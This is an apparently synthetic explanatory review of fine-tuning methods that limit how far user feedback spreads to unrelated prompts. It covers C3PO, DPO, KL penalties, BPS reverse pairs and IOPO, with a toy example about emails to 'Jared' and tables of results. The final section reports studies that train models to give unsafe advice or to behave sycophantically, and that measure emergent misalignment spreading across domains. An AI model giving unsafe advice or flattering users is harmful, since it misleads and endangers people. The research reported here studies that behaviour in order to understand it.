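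The SFT term also acts as a KL penalty. Averaged over many answers sampled from the base model, it equals KL(π₀‖π) plus a constant, an equivalence that *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) notes for SFT in general. The penalty is small for small drifts and disproportionately larger for large ones. If the landlord's share of short emails rose from 20% to 50%, the divergence would be 0.19, and at 80% it would be 0.83.

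The equivalence is loose, though, because C3PO stores only one answer per prompt. The term makes one particular email to the landlord more likely but contains no information about the other emails the base model might have written. Stephan and colleagues also sampled these answers with settings that favor likely words, which pulls the model toward a slightly more predictable version of the base model.

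A per-token KL penalty is stricter. At each position in the stored answer, it compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token. If the stored email begins "I am writing", the SFT term rewards the model for giving "writing" a high probability. The KL penalty also discourages changes to the probabilities of "emailing" and "contacting". With unlimited answers sampled directly from the base model, both penalties would have the same minimum. The SFT term constrains the model less when there is only one answer per prompt, and Stephan and colleagues found that this helped the model follow the feedback.

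Raising β mainly holds back the change the user wants. β sets the strength of a penalty on moving away from the reference model, and that penalty is averaged over the prompts in the preference data, which for C3PO are all in-scope. In the toy model without preservation terms, setting β to 2 limits the share of short emails to 50% for Jared, but the share for the landlord still rises from 20% to 33%.

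Even on the training prompts, β does not reliably keep the model close to the reference model. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, construct a case in which the reference model gives only two of three possible responses. A DPO-trained model can fit the rewards of those two closely while moving some probability to the third, which makes KL(π‖π₀) infinite. Their method, HyPO, adds an explicit KL penalty computed on answers the model generates during training. On a summarization task with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, HyPO cut the divergence from 44.9 to 27.1, and GPT-4 preferred its summaries somewhat more often than DPO's.

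| Pull toward the base model | Prompts it covers | What it holds in place |
|---|---|---|
| β in DPO | In-scope | The chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's |
| SFT term in C3PO | Near-scope and out-of-scope | The probability of one stored answer |
| Per-token KL | Near-scope and out-of-scope | The probabilities of all next tokens along a stored answer |
| KL term in HyPO | Those in the preference data | The probabilities of answers the model currently writes |

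HyPO's penalty would protect the landlord only if someone added prompts like his to the set HyPO samples from. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, makes the general point that controlling KL doesn't guarantee safety when prompts differ from those in training.

### What the theory can't predict

None of this shows how far a change will spread in a real network. In the toy model, the landlord's shift was half of Jared's only because both weights had equal influence. If the weight specific to Jared had three times the influence of the shared one, the same training would raise the landlord's share of short emails to about 30% instead of 80%. The DPO loss would end at the same value in both cases, so a developer couldn't tell from the loss how far the change had spread.

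In Ren and Sutherland's formula, that influence is part of K. K depends on the network's weights, the prompts and the responses, so the feedback sentence alone is not enough to determine it. Researchers can estimate K for a given model and pair of prompts, but the formula covers only a single small training step. Extending it to a whole training run requires the relative influence of different prompts to stay fairly stable, an assumption Ren and Sutherland support with experiments.

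The effects of the preservation terms spread in the same way. Training the model to keep emails to the landlord long can also lengthen emails to Jared, and it may or may not stop an email to a dentist, which was never in the data, from getting shorter. The theory doesn't even predict whether a text message to Jared, which shares his name with one set of prompts but differs from it in format, would get shorter or longer overall.

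## The controlled test with 100 pieces of feedback

Theory can't predict how far a change will spread in a real network, so researchers have to train one and measure the result. In 2024, Stephan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 separately on each of 100 pieces of feedback and checked how its answers changed where the feedback applied and where it didn't.

### The feedback and the training

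The researchers wrote 50 of the pieces and used GPT-4 to generate the other 50. The researchers' half includes the sentence about Jared and many other kinds of condition. One piece asks the model to "speak like a pirate" when the subject is cars. Another limits workout plans to at most three different exercises, but only on Mondays and Tuesdays. A third asks the model to use Elixir if a question calls for code and the user hasn't named a language. A few pieces supply a fact instead of asking for a style, such as that the user lives in Alaska.

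The half of the feedback that GPT-4 wrote reads more like a list of writing assignments than like user complaints. It includes hexameter for epic fantasy verse and cooking metaphors for a culinary school's newsletter. The researchers told GPT-4 to avoid anything a model would already do well, but it still proposed bulleted lists for product features, which many chat models produce without being asked. Feedback like that leaves little room for any method to improve on the base model.

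The C3PO pipeline then supplied the prompts for each piece of feedback, including 960 near-scope and 960 out-of-scope prompts. The researchers used 80% of the prompts in each category for training and validation and kept the rest for testing. They trained for one pass over the data with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's weights and learns a much smaller set of numbers to add to them.

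### The three scores

Every score compares a new response with the base model's response to the same prompt. For 14 of the human-written pieces, such as those about length or particular words, the researchers used a simple rule to check whether each response followed the feedback. The new response gets 1 if only it follows the feedback, −1 if only the base model's does, and 0 if both or neither do. For the other 86 pieces, GPT-4 rated on a five-point scale which response implemented the feedback better, and the researchers rescaled its ratings to run from −1 to 1.

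They combined these comparisons as follows:

- In-scope adherence is the average over in-scope test prompts, so higher is better.
- Out-of-scope change is the average over near-scope and out-of-scope test prompts, ignoring the sign, so lower is better. An email to the landlord that follows the Jared rule less than before counts as much as one that follows it more.
- The overall score is (adherence + 1 − change) / 2.

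A model that gave the same answers as before would score 0 for adherence and 0 for change, so 0.5 overall. By this measure, any method that scored below 0.5 did more harm than good.

Random variation makes that baseline slightly imprecise. Mistral picked its words partly at random, so two answers from the untouched model to the same landlord prompt would differ. The change score ignores signs, so these differences don't cancel out. The researchers did not report how much the untouched model differs from itself. The lowest change they measured for any method was 0.133, so the noise is probably no larger than that, but it may account for part of every change score below.

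### Results for six methods

| Method | How the model gets the feedback | In-scope adherence | Out-of-scope change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | In the prompt, with an instruction to apply it only where relevant | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| In-context with reasoning | In the prompt, but the model first explains whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
| Context distillation | SFT on the revised in-scope responses | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.6005 |
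| Context distillation with negatives | The same, plus SFT on the base model's answers to other prompts | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
| DPO alone | In-scope preference pairs | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.4045 |
| C3PO | In-scope preference pairs plus the preservation terms | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.7065 |

C3PO had the best overall score. It led the runner-up by about 0.09, and their reported margins of error are 0.024 and 0.021, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

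Putting the feedback in the prompt gave the highest adherence, but it also changed many answers that should have stayed the same, even though the prompt included an instruction to be selective. Asking the model to reason first halved this unwanted change but reduced adherence by 40%, apparently because Mistral often concluded that relevant feedback didn't apply. The wording probably hurt the results too, since the instructions called for a "revised response" when there was no earlier response to revise.

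DPO alone scored 0.4045, which is worse than not training the model. It had the lowest adherence of the six methods as well as the most change, so overapplying the feedback was not its only problem. A sample that Stephan and colleagues print suggests what went wrong. The feedback asked for a question-and-answer format in brochures for a healthcare clinic, and the near-scope prompt asked for a discussion of how to develop a health insurance chatbot. The DPO-trained model replied with more than 20 questions and answers, most of the questions beginning "How does the chatbot handle", so it had both applied the format too widely and started to repeat itself.

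On the same prompt, context distillation also produced questions and answers, but they were sensible. With the feedback in its prompt, Mistral wrote a normal outline but added an unrequested section about brochures in question-and-answer format. C3PO's answer was an ordinary step-by-step discussion, much like the base model's.

The scores are consistent with DPO alone having damaged the model's writing. Adding the base model's answers to the training data lowered adherence for context distillation from 0.470 to 0.367 but raised it for DPO from 0.326 to 0.563. The preservation terms therefore seem to have kept the model writing coherently on in-scope prompts too, including emails to Jared. A gentler DPO run might have avoided the damage, so DPO alone may be a weaker baseline than it needed to be.

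The cleanest comparison is between C3PO and context distillation with negatives. Both used the same in-scope revisions and the same kinds of answers to preserve, and their out-of-scope change was nearly the same. Only C3PO also trained on the rejected responses, and its adherence was 0.196 higher. This is the study's best evidence that preference pairs are worth using, although the two methods may not have been equally well tuned.

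### How large the improvement is

In the table, out-of-scope change fell from 0.503 with prompting to 0.150 with C3PO, a drop of 0.353, or 70%. Adherence was 17% lower than with prompting. These results don't closely match the abstract, where Stephan and colleagues say that C3PO reduces overgeneralization by 30% while following feedback about as well as prompting does.

The 30% probably loosely describes the drop of 0.353 in percentage points. In a bar chart of similar results, the researchers label the vertical axis as the percentage of prompts where the model applied the feedback. That label is misleading because most of the scores come from GPT-4's comparisons. A change score of 0.5 could mean that half of the answers changed a lot or that all of them changed moderately.

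The table also averages near-scope and out-of-scope prompts. If C3PO hardly affected out-of-scope prompts like the question about the sky, its change on near-scope prompts could be close to 0.30 and the average would still be 0.150. The bar chart shows the two sets separately, without printed values, and the researchers report large reductions in both.

Whether C3PO is the best choice depends partly on how much each kind of error matters. The overall score weights adherence and preservation equally, and prompting would score higher than C3PO only if adherence counted about three times as much as preservation.

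The comparison between C3PO and the unchanged model is closer. The unchanged model would win if adherence had less than 21% of the total weight. If a user emailed Jared in one request out of fifty and every request counted equally, adherence would have a weight of 2%. That weighting underrates C3PO, because half of the average comes from near-scope prompts, which are rarer in ordinary use, and some of the measured change is noise. Users may also not mind a slightly shorter email to their landlord. Still, when the feedback rarely applies, small changes to unrelated answers can add up to more than its benefit.

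### Why adherence and spillover rose together

Stephan and colleagues also plotted in-scope adherence against out-of-scope change and fitted a line for each method. They used orthogonal regression, which measures each point's distance at a right angle to the line and so allows for error in both scores. The existing methods had steep lines, meaning that high adherence strongly predicted a large out-of-scope change, while C3PO's line was much flatter.

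The plot doesn't quite establish that teaching a model the same feedback more thoroughly causes more spillover, because its points presumably represent different pieces of feedback. Some feedback could change almost any answer. A model taught to use emojis can add them to a biology lesson or a poem, but a rule that wedding venues in California must be directly on the ocean wouldn't apply to an answer about calculus. Part of the slope may therefore come from differences in the feedback rather than from the training.

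This doesn't explain why C3PO's line is flatter, since every method had to learn the same 100 pieces of feedback. Even feedback that could easily overgeneralize mostly changed responses only where it applied.

### Which settings mattered

The researchers chose their settings by trying alternatives on 10 of the human-written pieces of feedback. Those 10 also appear to be in the final test, so about a tenth of the test feedback had already been used to choose the settings.

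| Setting | What they tried | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| λ₁, weight on out-of-scope answers | A range of values | It had to be above zero, but the exact value mattered little; 0.2 was best |
| λ₂, weight on near-scope answers | A range of values | It had to be above zero; above 0.1, adherence fell sharply and spillover barely improved |
| β in DPO | 0.05 | Lower adherence and more spillover than at 0.1 |
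| β in DPO | 0.15 and 0.25 | Lower adherence, with no other effect |
| Learning rate | 0.0000001 to 0.0001 | Below 0.00001, the model never learned the feedback well enough |
| Passes over the data | More than one | Little difference, but sometimes more spillover |
| LoRA rank, which sets how many numbers LoRA trains | Below and above 64 | Lower adherence below 64, worse writing above it |

The result for λ₂ differs from the toy model's. In Mistral, protecting near-scope prompts more worsened results on in-scope ones, whereas in the toy model, protecting the landlord's emails did not worsen Jared's. Extra passes over the data made little difference, so wrong scope labels or a network that couldn't tell the prompts apart are more likely causes than stopping training too early.

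λ₁ behaved differently, probably because a question about the Haitian revolution has so little in common with an email to Jared that training on one hardly affects the other.

As the theory implies, raising β held back the wanted change without limiting spillover. Lowering it to 0.05 should have amplified the wanted change, but adherence fell. A short LoRA run doesn't reach the optimum that the formula describes, and a smaller β may have pushed the model toward the kind of broken text that DPO alone produced.

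When Stephan and colleagues replaced the SFT preservation terms with the per-token KL penalty, adherence fell substantially. They suggest that a model needs some freedom to make subtle changes to its other answers while it learns the feedback. The KL penalty may instead have been too strong at the weight they used. They don't report retuning it, so a weaker penalty might have worked as well as the original terms.

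### Adding two pieces of feedback together

Retraining the model on all the feedback each time a user adds a correction would be slow, so the researchers tried training a separate set of LoRA weights for each of two pieces of feedback and adding both sets to the same model.

They did this for 10 pairs, 20 pieces in all. On average, the combined models followed each piece almost as well as models trained on it alone, and changed out-of-scope behavior to the same degree. A user could apparently add or remove a correction without disturbing the others, which would recover one of the main advantages of keeping feedback in the prompt.

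But these results only cover pairs. A user might have forty corrections, and small disturbances that go unnoticed in pairs might accumulate when forty sets of changes are combined. It is also hard to tell from the average how well this works when pieces of feedback conflict. One piece in the collection is to answer Python questions with only a code snippet. Another is to answer computer science questions with only a brief overview, then ask what the user wants to learn more about. A Python question falls under both. Adding the weights gives the model no rule for which piece to follow, whereas a user could write such a rule into a prompt. Stephan and colleagues describe this part of their work as an initial investigation.

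### What the test could not measure

All 100 pieces of feedback state when they apply. The researchers told GPT-4 to invent an effect and a domain and join them with a word such as "when", "for" or "in", and they wrote their own pieces in much the same form. People often leave the domain out. A user who reads a long email to Jared and replies "too long" might mean this email, all emails to Jared, all work emails or everything the model writes. C3PO needs a domain before it can generate any prompts, so this experiment mostly tests whether a model can limit feedback to a domain that has already been specified.

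Even a stated domain can be narrower than what the user wants. In the feedback about Alaska, the user asks the model to remember where they live "when answering questions related to weather". Many users would also like the model to remember it when suggesting garden plants. If GPT-4 wrote a gardening question as a near-scope prompt, a helpful answer that used the location would count as overgeneralization in the study.

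GPT-4 also wrote half of the feedback and all of the in-scope and near-scope prompts, and it judged the results for 86 of the 100 pieces. C3PO was trained on hundreds of GPT-4's examples of prompts just outside each scope, then was tested on new ones that GPT-4 wrote in the same categories. The prompted model had only the feedback sentence. Some of C3PO's lead over prompting may therefore come from learning where GPT-4 puts the boundary, which may differ from where a user would put it. Context distillation with negatives had the same advantage, so this can't explain why C3PO did better than that method.

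The judge's instructions could also have hidden spillover. GPT-4 saw the prompt, both responses and the full feedback, and had to decide which response implemented the feedback better. Given two emails to the landlord, a careful judge could decide that the feedback concerns only Jared, so neither email implements it, and rate them as equal even if one had shrunk to a single line. GPT-4 evidently didn't always reason this way, since prompting reached a change score of 0.503. But it may have missed some changes, and random variation in the answers would have added others, so the ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than the exact scores.

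The change score also measures only the quality the feedback is about. If training on the Jared sentence made the model worse at arithmetic without making its answers shorter, out-of-scope change would be zero. Stephan and colleagues include instructions for having GPT-4 compare the general helpfulness of two answers, but they report no helpfulness scores. One of their samples suggests that such scores would have been useful, though a single sample proves little. C3PO's clinic brochure correctly uses questions and answers, but one answer ends with "These programs include:" and no list follows.

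The test involved no users, so it didn't measure whether the trained model did what people giving feedback meant, or whether they would have noticed the changes elsewhere. The choice of model also limits how well the results apply in 2026. Current models are far better at working out when an instruction applies, so the prompting results are probably the most outdated. A better base model should also write better revisions for C3PO to train on, so it's unclear how the gap between C3PO and prompting would change.

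### Later work on newer models

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of this experiment or used C3PO as a baseline for a later method. Tayal and colleagues don't discuss C3PO in their survey of verbal feedback. *More Than a Score* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, mentions synthetic preference data with limits on unrelated changes as one way to train on verbal feedback, but develops a different approach. Researchers have kept working on turning feedback into weight changes, but they have mostly measured whether the model improves at its tasks.

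Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train models directly on users' follow-up messages. They cite C3PO among methods that need explicit preference annotation, although C3PO labels its pairs automatically. Their own method needs no pairs. It shows the model the user's follow-up message, recalculates how probable each word of the original answer would have been, and trains the model toward the new probabilities. If a user complains "I said YES or NO only", for example, the extra words after "YES" become less probable. As in context distillation, the target is a version of the model that has seen the feedback.

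They trained four models on about 14,000 real conversations and tested them on general benchmarks. Qwen3-8B improved on every benchmark. Its score rose from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of instruction following and from 62.5 to 63.3 on a test of knowledge. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on a test of chat quality but lost 1.2 on difficult math and coding prompts.

These results show that training on verbal feedback need not damage a model's general abilities, which the C3PO study did not measure. But a model could keep its scores on all of these tests while shortening every email it writes, so the results don't show that feedback stays within its scope. The method also has no near-scope prompts to keep the model from shortening emails the feedback doesn't cover, although a complaint in one conversation may well apply only to that conversation.

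In *vSFT*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid a separate training run for each piece of feedback by training a second network in advance to convert feedback directly into LoRA weights. An agent based on Qwen3-4B attempts a task, a supervising model generates an explanation of what went wrong, and the second network turns that explanation into weights for the next attempt. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, the success rate was 13.9% higher than with Reflexion, which keeps the explanations in the prompt.

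For Mistral in 2024, prompting gave better adherence than any form of training, so the advantage of moving feedback into the weights seems to depend on the model, the method and the task. An agent that has failed at a household task also has a different problem from a user who wants shorter emails to one person. Wen and colleagues replace the added weights at every attempt, so a correction doesn't affect anything else. They also merge weights from individual tasks into a lasting change and find that it helps with new tasks. Affecting new tasks is the goal for an agent's skills, but it would be overgeneralization for the Jared sentence, and they don't test for that.

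Repeating the 2024 experiment on a current model would be fairly easy because Stephan and colleagues published all 100 pieces of feedback and the instructions they gave GPT-4. Comparing the unmodified model with itself would take little extra work and show how much of the measured change is noise.

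## Experiments that show the model where a rejected response would be right

C3PO's training data include long emails that the model should still write, but no pair in which a long email is preferred to a short one. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (BPS), from October 2026, adds such pairs. It finds a second prompt that a rejected response would suit and marks it as the chosen response for that prompt. It then trains the model with ordinary DPO, without preservation terms.

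### From one near miss to two preference pairs

The researchers began with 2,000 prompts whose constraints are easy to check, such as a required keyword or a fixed number of bullet points. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model from Alibaba, answered each prompt three times. Of these answers, 2,428 were near misses, meaning they met at least half of their constraints but not all.

One prompt asked which country has the world's largest clock. The answer had to be in Ukrainian, open with the word "grandfather", include the word "emotion" and end with a postscript. Qwen followed most of the formatting rules but wrote about Russia, the world's largest country, instead of the world's largest clock.

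A stronger model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then wrote a hint about what to fix, and Qwen revised its answer. The revision correctly described a clock in Mecca. The two answers form a forward pair, in which the Mecca answer is preferred to the Russia answer under the original prompt. The researchers kept a revision only if it met every constraint, which left 1,443 forward pairs.

For the reverse pair, Gemini summarized what the failed answer had accomplished and wrote a new prompt to fit it. This prompt asks for the largest country by area, with the explanation in Ukrainian and the same opening word and closing phrase, so the Russia answer is chosen and the Mecca answer is rejected. Answers that were false, unsafe or incomplete didn't qualify. A separate judging step checked that each new prompt made sense on its own, that the failed answer fully satisfied it and that the correction was clearly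 worse. Of 316 candidates, 282 passed.

The clock example is unusual because only 8 of the 282 reverse pairs involve a change of subject. In 153 of the reverse pairs, the failed answer had the wrong format or structure.

Human annotators largely agreed with the labels. Three people judged each of 200 held-out cases, seeing only the fitting prompt and the two responses in random order. The majority preferred the failed response in 99% of cases and considered 91% of the prompts natural. Half of the cases came from a second pipeline that used Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 instead of Gemini, and annotators rated only 83% of its prompts natural. Only one of the 200 prompts revealed the content of the response.

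### Why not just delete or flip the broken constraint?

*Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) uses a simpler method than writing a new prompt for every failure. It deletes from the prompt the constraints that a response broke, then treats the response as a success. This is enough for a method that learns from single responses, but it doesn't work for a preference pair, because the corrected response usually satisfies the shortened prompt too, so there is no reason to prefer the failed one.

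Flipping a constraint does create a preference. In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) address pairs in which the chosen response breaks some constraints that the rejected one meets. DPO on such a pair can teach the model to break those constraints. Their method, RPO, reverses each constraint that the chosen response broke, so that the response meets every constraint. For example, "fewer than 200 words" becomes "at least 200 words". They also require a larger gap between responses that differ on more constraints.

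With Llama-3.1-8B, RPO averaged 67.1 on SysBench, a test of following system prompts over several turns, compared with 62.5 for DPO. RPO scored 65.5 without the requirement for a larger gap, so most of the gain came from the flipped constraints.

When Huang and colleagues checked 500 mechanical flips by hand, 8.4% were unacceptable and another 2.4% of the constraints had no opposite. For example, ending with a period is not the opposite of ending with an exclamation mark. Even a correct flip can produce a request that nobody would make. In one of their samples, an instruction to clarify the topic becomes one to keep it vague so that users won't understand how their answers are rated.

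An earlier dataset came closer to BPS by changing the situation instead of the rule. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to write pairs of situations that reverse which of two responses is better. For example, one essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza suits a nutrition class, while another suits a business competition. The researchers trained a reward model on data that included these pairs, and its accuracy on new pairs rose from 75% to 96%. But that model only scores responses, so the result doesn't show that a model that writes them would improve as much.

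### A reverse pair for the Jared email

BPS has not been applied to the Jared sentence, so this example is hypothetical. The original prompt is "Write an email to my boss Jared asking to move Thursday's budget review to Friday." In the forward pair, the three-line email is chosen and the four-paragraph email is rejected. For the reverse pair, suppose the user also has a friend named Jared, who runs the budget review at their housing co-op. A prompt that fits the four-paragraph email could be "Write an email to my friend Jared asking to move Thursday's budget review to Friday." The same email, unchanged, is now the chosen response.

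The validation step might well reject this pair, because a three-line email to a friend would also be fine. Adding "explain the conflict and apologize properly" to the prompt would make the long email clearly better. But then the model could learn to write at length when asked, which it probably does already, and still shorten emails to friends when the prompt doesn't mention length.

Reverse pairs can also overcorrect. In the earlier two-email example, DPO with β = 1 raises the share of short emails to the boss from 20% to 80%. If the pairs for the friend are the same but with the labels swapped, the same formula lowers the share of short emails to the friend to about 1.5%. The user wanted emails to friends to stay as they were, but the optimum makes them longer.

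Some feedback can't have reverse pairs. If the feedback is not to answer calculus questions, the rejected response would be a solution to a calculus problem. Any prompt that this solution fits is a calculus question, so the feedback applies there too. The method works only when the rejected response would also make sense outside the feedback's scope, as an email to Jared often would.

### How far the rejection spreads

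The researchers compared the two responses in 146 held-out cases, under both the original prompt and the fitting one. They measured how far training had moved the model toward the response that should win, adjusted for length, and called this the margin. The base model's margin is zero by definition. Ranking accuracy is the share of cases with a positive margin.

| Training data | Margin, original prompt | Accuracy, original prompt | Margin, fitting prompt | Accuracy, fitting prompt |
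|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pairs only | 0.541 | 99.3% | −0.349 | 6.8% |
| Forward pairs, 282 of them duplicated | 0.517 | 99.3% | −0.334 | 6.8% |
| Forward pairs plus 282 with flipped constraints | 0.213 | 95.9% | −0.057 | 32.9% |
| Forward pairs plus 282 BPS reverse pairs | 0.293 | 100.0% | 0.011 | 62.3% |

The first row is direct evidence of spillover. In 93% of cases, training on forward pairs alone moved the model against the failed response even under prompts where that response was appropriate. On average, the unwanted shift was about two-thirds as large as the wanted one. In a second set of 151 cases built with Kimi, the ratio was a little under half.

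Adding BPS reverse pairs brought the average margin under the fitting prompt back to almost exactly zero. The 62.3% accuracy mostly reflects small shifts in both directions around the base model's original preference. This is close to ideal for a user who wants other emails left alone, but it would be disappointing for someone who wanted the model to learn a strong preference for the failed response under the fitting prompt.

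The reverse pairs also weakened the wanted change. Under the original prompt, the model still moved in the right direction every time, but the margin fell from 0.541 to 0.293. Accuracy does not reflect this drop because it measures only the direction. The margin fell less in the Kimi cases, from 0.854 to 0.663.

How far the rejection spread depended on how the two prompts differed. When they differed in format or structure, training on forward pairs alone gave the right direction under the fitting prompt only 2% of the time. When they asked about different subjects, as in the clock example, it did so in 60% of cases, though there were only 10. The researchers also rebuilt the method for function calling, in which a model fills in the arguments of a software command. An argument that is wrong for one request can be right for another, and forward pairs alone gave 76% accuracy under the fitting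 request. BPS raised this to 82%. The boss and friend prompts in the Jared example differ by a single word, so they may be closer to the hard cases.

This kind of spillover occurs with SFT as well as DPO. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, trained models on multiple-choice dilemmas in which the prompt states a preference, such as taking or avoiding risks. After SFT on only one side of each preference, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the other side fell from 64% to 35%. Training on both sides raised it to 82%. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the untrained side instead rose from 55% to 64%, so one-sided training doesn't always reduce accuracy on the other side.

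Some spread to other prompts is also useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that the influence of rejected responses on unseen prompts may be part of why DPO generalizes better than SFT. A user who complains about long emails to Jared wants the lesson to carry over to new emails to Jared, and reverse pairs could also prevent some of that useful generalization.

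### How much the matching prompt matters

The duplicated pairs in the table rule out extra training data as the reason BPS works. The flipped constraints had only about half the accuracy of BPS, but they moved the average margin more than four-fifths of the way back to zero. The held-out cases also came from the BPS pipeline, so their prompts were probably more like BPS's training prompts than like the flipped ones. BPS still looks better, partly because the flipped constraints weakened the wanted change more, but the gap in accuracy overstates its advantage.

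In another control, the researchers kept the reverse pairs but shuffled the fitting prompts among them, so that each pair had an unrelated prompt. They scored this version only on benchmarks, including IFBench, which tests instruction following, and Multi-IF, which consists of three-turn conversations in eight languages.

| Training data | IFBench | Multi-IF, turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
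| None (base model) | 33.6 | 85.7 | 78.1 | 69.5 |
| Forward pairs only | 34.4 | 87.2 | 75.8 | 66.1 |
| With shuffled prompts | 33.2 | 87.6 | 77.4 | 68.3 |
| With flipped constraints | 32.6 | 86.9 | 77.9 | 69.3 |
| With BPS reverse pairs | 35.5 | 87.9 | 79.2 | 70.5 |

Forward pairs alone improved the first turn but made the second and third worse than the base model's. A developer who tested only single questions would have missed the decline. BPS improved all three turns, and its lead over forward pairs grew from 0.7 points on the first turn to 4.3 on the third.

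The shuffled prompts recovered half of that third-turn gap, even though they contain no sensible information about where a response belongs. Part of the benefit seems to come from praising the failed responses somewhere, which offsets the general push against them. The shuffled version's result on the margin test would show how much of the improvement there depends on matching prompts.

BPS used about one reverse pair for every five forward pairs. With three for every ten, the IFBench score fell to 32.8, below the score with no reverse pairs. However, the higher ratio may not be the cause. BPS had already used every reverse pair that passed validation, so raising the ratio required either other reverse pairs or fewer forward pairs.

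Forward pairs also made the model much more verbose. Its average IFBench answer grew from 1,584 tokens to 5,920, compared with 2,565 under BPS. The researchers suggest that longer answers are a way of covering more constraints. Many answers may also have run on until they hit the 8,192-token limit, which would fit the repetitive writing that DPO alone produced in the C3PO experiment.

Stopping training earlier didn't solve the problem. After 60 steps instead of 100, the model trained on forward pairs scored 36.2 on IFBench, slightly above BPS, but its third-turn score was still only 66.7.

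### Comparing the two prompts inside the loss

*IOPO* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) had already tried to make a model pay closer attention to its prompt by using crossed pairs. The method takes two nearly identical instructions with different constraints and uses the correct response to each as the wrong response to the other. Unlike BPS, it also changes the loss.

Let m₁ be the quantity inside the logistic function in the DPO loss for the first instruction, and m₂ the same for the second. Both grow as the model moves toward the matching response. The two losses are:

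- DPO on both pairs: −log σ(m₁) − log σ(m₂)
- IOPO: −log σ(m₁ + m₂)

This difference affects spillover. In the earlier toy model, weight a raises the log-odds of a short email for everyone, and weight b raises them only for the boss. For the boss, where the short email should be preferred, m₁ is β(a + b). For the friend, where the long one should be preferred, m₂ is −βa. The sum is βb, so a drops out and IOPO never changes it. IOPO therefore shortens the boss's emails without changing the friend's. DPO on the two separate pairs would eventually push a below its starting value, which would make the friend's emails longer.

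Real networks don't separate so neatly. A large m₁ can also offset a negative m₂, so a low IOPO loss doesn't guarantee that the model prefers the right response under both prompts.

IOPO did better than DPO on every benchmark Zhang and colleagues used. With Qwen2-7B, the strict score on IFEval, a standard test of following checkable instructions, rose from 52.7 to 59.9. They also ran ordinary DPO on both crossed pairs, which is close to what BPS does, and found gains on IFEval but losses on parts of another benchmark. This is a reason for some caution about changing only the data, although their pairs didn't start from the model's own near misses. IOPO needs about twice as much memory as DPO because it processes all four combinations of instruction and response.

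### From written constraints to a user's sentence

In all of these experiments, the prompt contains the relevant constraint or preference. A BPS prompt specifies two bullet points or a particular keyword, whereas a request to a C3PO-trained model doesn't mention length. BPS may make a model more sensitive to its prompt in general, but nobody has tested whether reverse pairs can stop a model from applying a user's feedback outside its scope.

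Even when a constraint is written in the prompt, models don't follow it reliably across similar prompts. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ten versions of each IFEval prompt, changing, for example, "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". GPT-5's score was 18% lower when it had to get all ten right. BPS writes only one fitting prompt for each failure, which may not be enough to teach a model where a boundary lies.

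A fairly simple direct test would be to take C3PO's 100 pieces of feedback, add validated reverse pairs wherever the rejected response suits a near-scope prompt, and measure in-scope adherence and out-of-scope change. Running it with and without C3PO's preservation terms would show whether reverse pairs can replace those terms or only supplement them. The preservation terms would probably still be needed to stop emails to friends from getting longer.

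Feedback can also apply to only part of an answer, such as "keep the opening paragraph to one sentence when emailing Jared." *ScopeIF* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trains models on constraints like this. It uses "scope" to mean the part of a response that a constraint covers, such as the last sentence of every paragraph, not the set of prompts where feedback applies. The method uses reinforcement learning and gives partial credit for near misses, so a paragraph two words too long scores better than one fifty words too long. On the paper's own test, the share of answers from Qwen3-4B that met every constraint rose from 5% to 15%, while DPO on the same instructions reached only 6%. But the reward checks only the parts that a constraint names, so a model that cut every paragraph to one sentence would lose no reward unless another constraint required longer paragraphs.

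## Experiments on what keeps a trained behavior in its context

The experiments below train a behavior in one context, such as medical advice, and measure how often it appears in others, such as home repair. They use demonstrations or rewards instead of data generated from one sentence of feedback, so they are evidence about why behaviors spread, not about how well a method like C3PO works. Many of them deliberately train harmful behavior. They build on a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that a model trained on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, can start to behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment.

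### Learning and spread rise together

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models to give unsafe advice or to agree with whatever the user believes (sycophancy). The unsafe training examples came from a single domain, either medicine or extreme sports, but the tests also covered cooking, home repair, cybersecurity and social advice. The researchers varied the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings to produce many models that had learned the same behavior to different degrees.

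For each pair of domains, the rates inside and outside the training domain fell close to a straight line after a probit transform, and the five models largely shared that line. The transform replaces each rate with the point on the standard bell curve that has that share of the area under the curve to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where rates have little room to change.

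Two invented lines, both with an intercept of −0.5, show what the slope does:

| Rate in the training domain | After the transform | Rate elsewhere, slope 0.6 | Rate elsewhere, slope 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | −1 | 14% | 21% |
| 50% | 0 | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 1 | 54% | 42% |
| 98% | 2 | 76% | 54% |

With equal intercepts, the shallower line means less spread only once the model has learned the behavior well.

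The real lines explained at least 90% of the variation in 14 domain pairs. They were less reliable for predicting a model left out of the fit, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. OLMo-3-7B was one exception. Its slope from extreme sports to medicine was 0.16, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. The choice of judge changed the rates a great deal, but they still fell along a line. For example, stricter judging instructions cut the share of answers rated unsafe from 25% to 4%.

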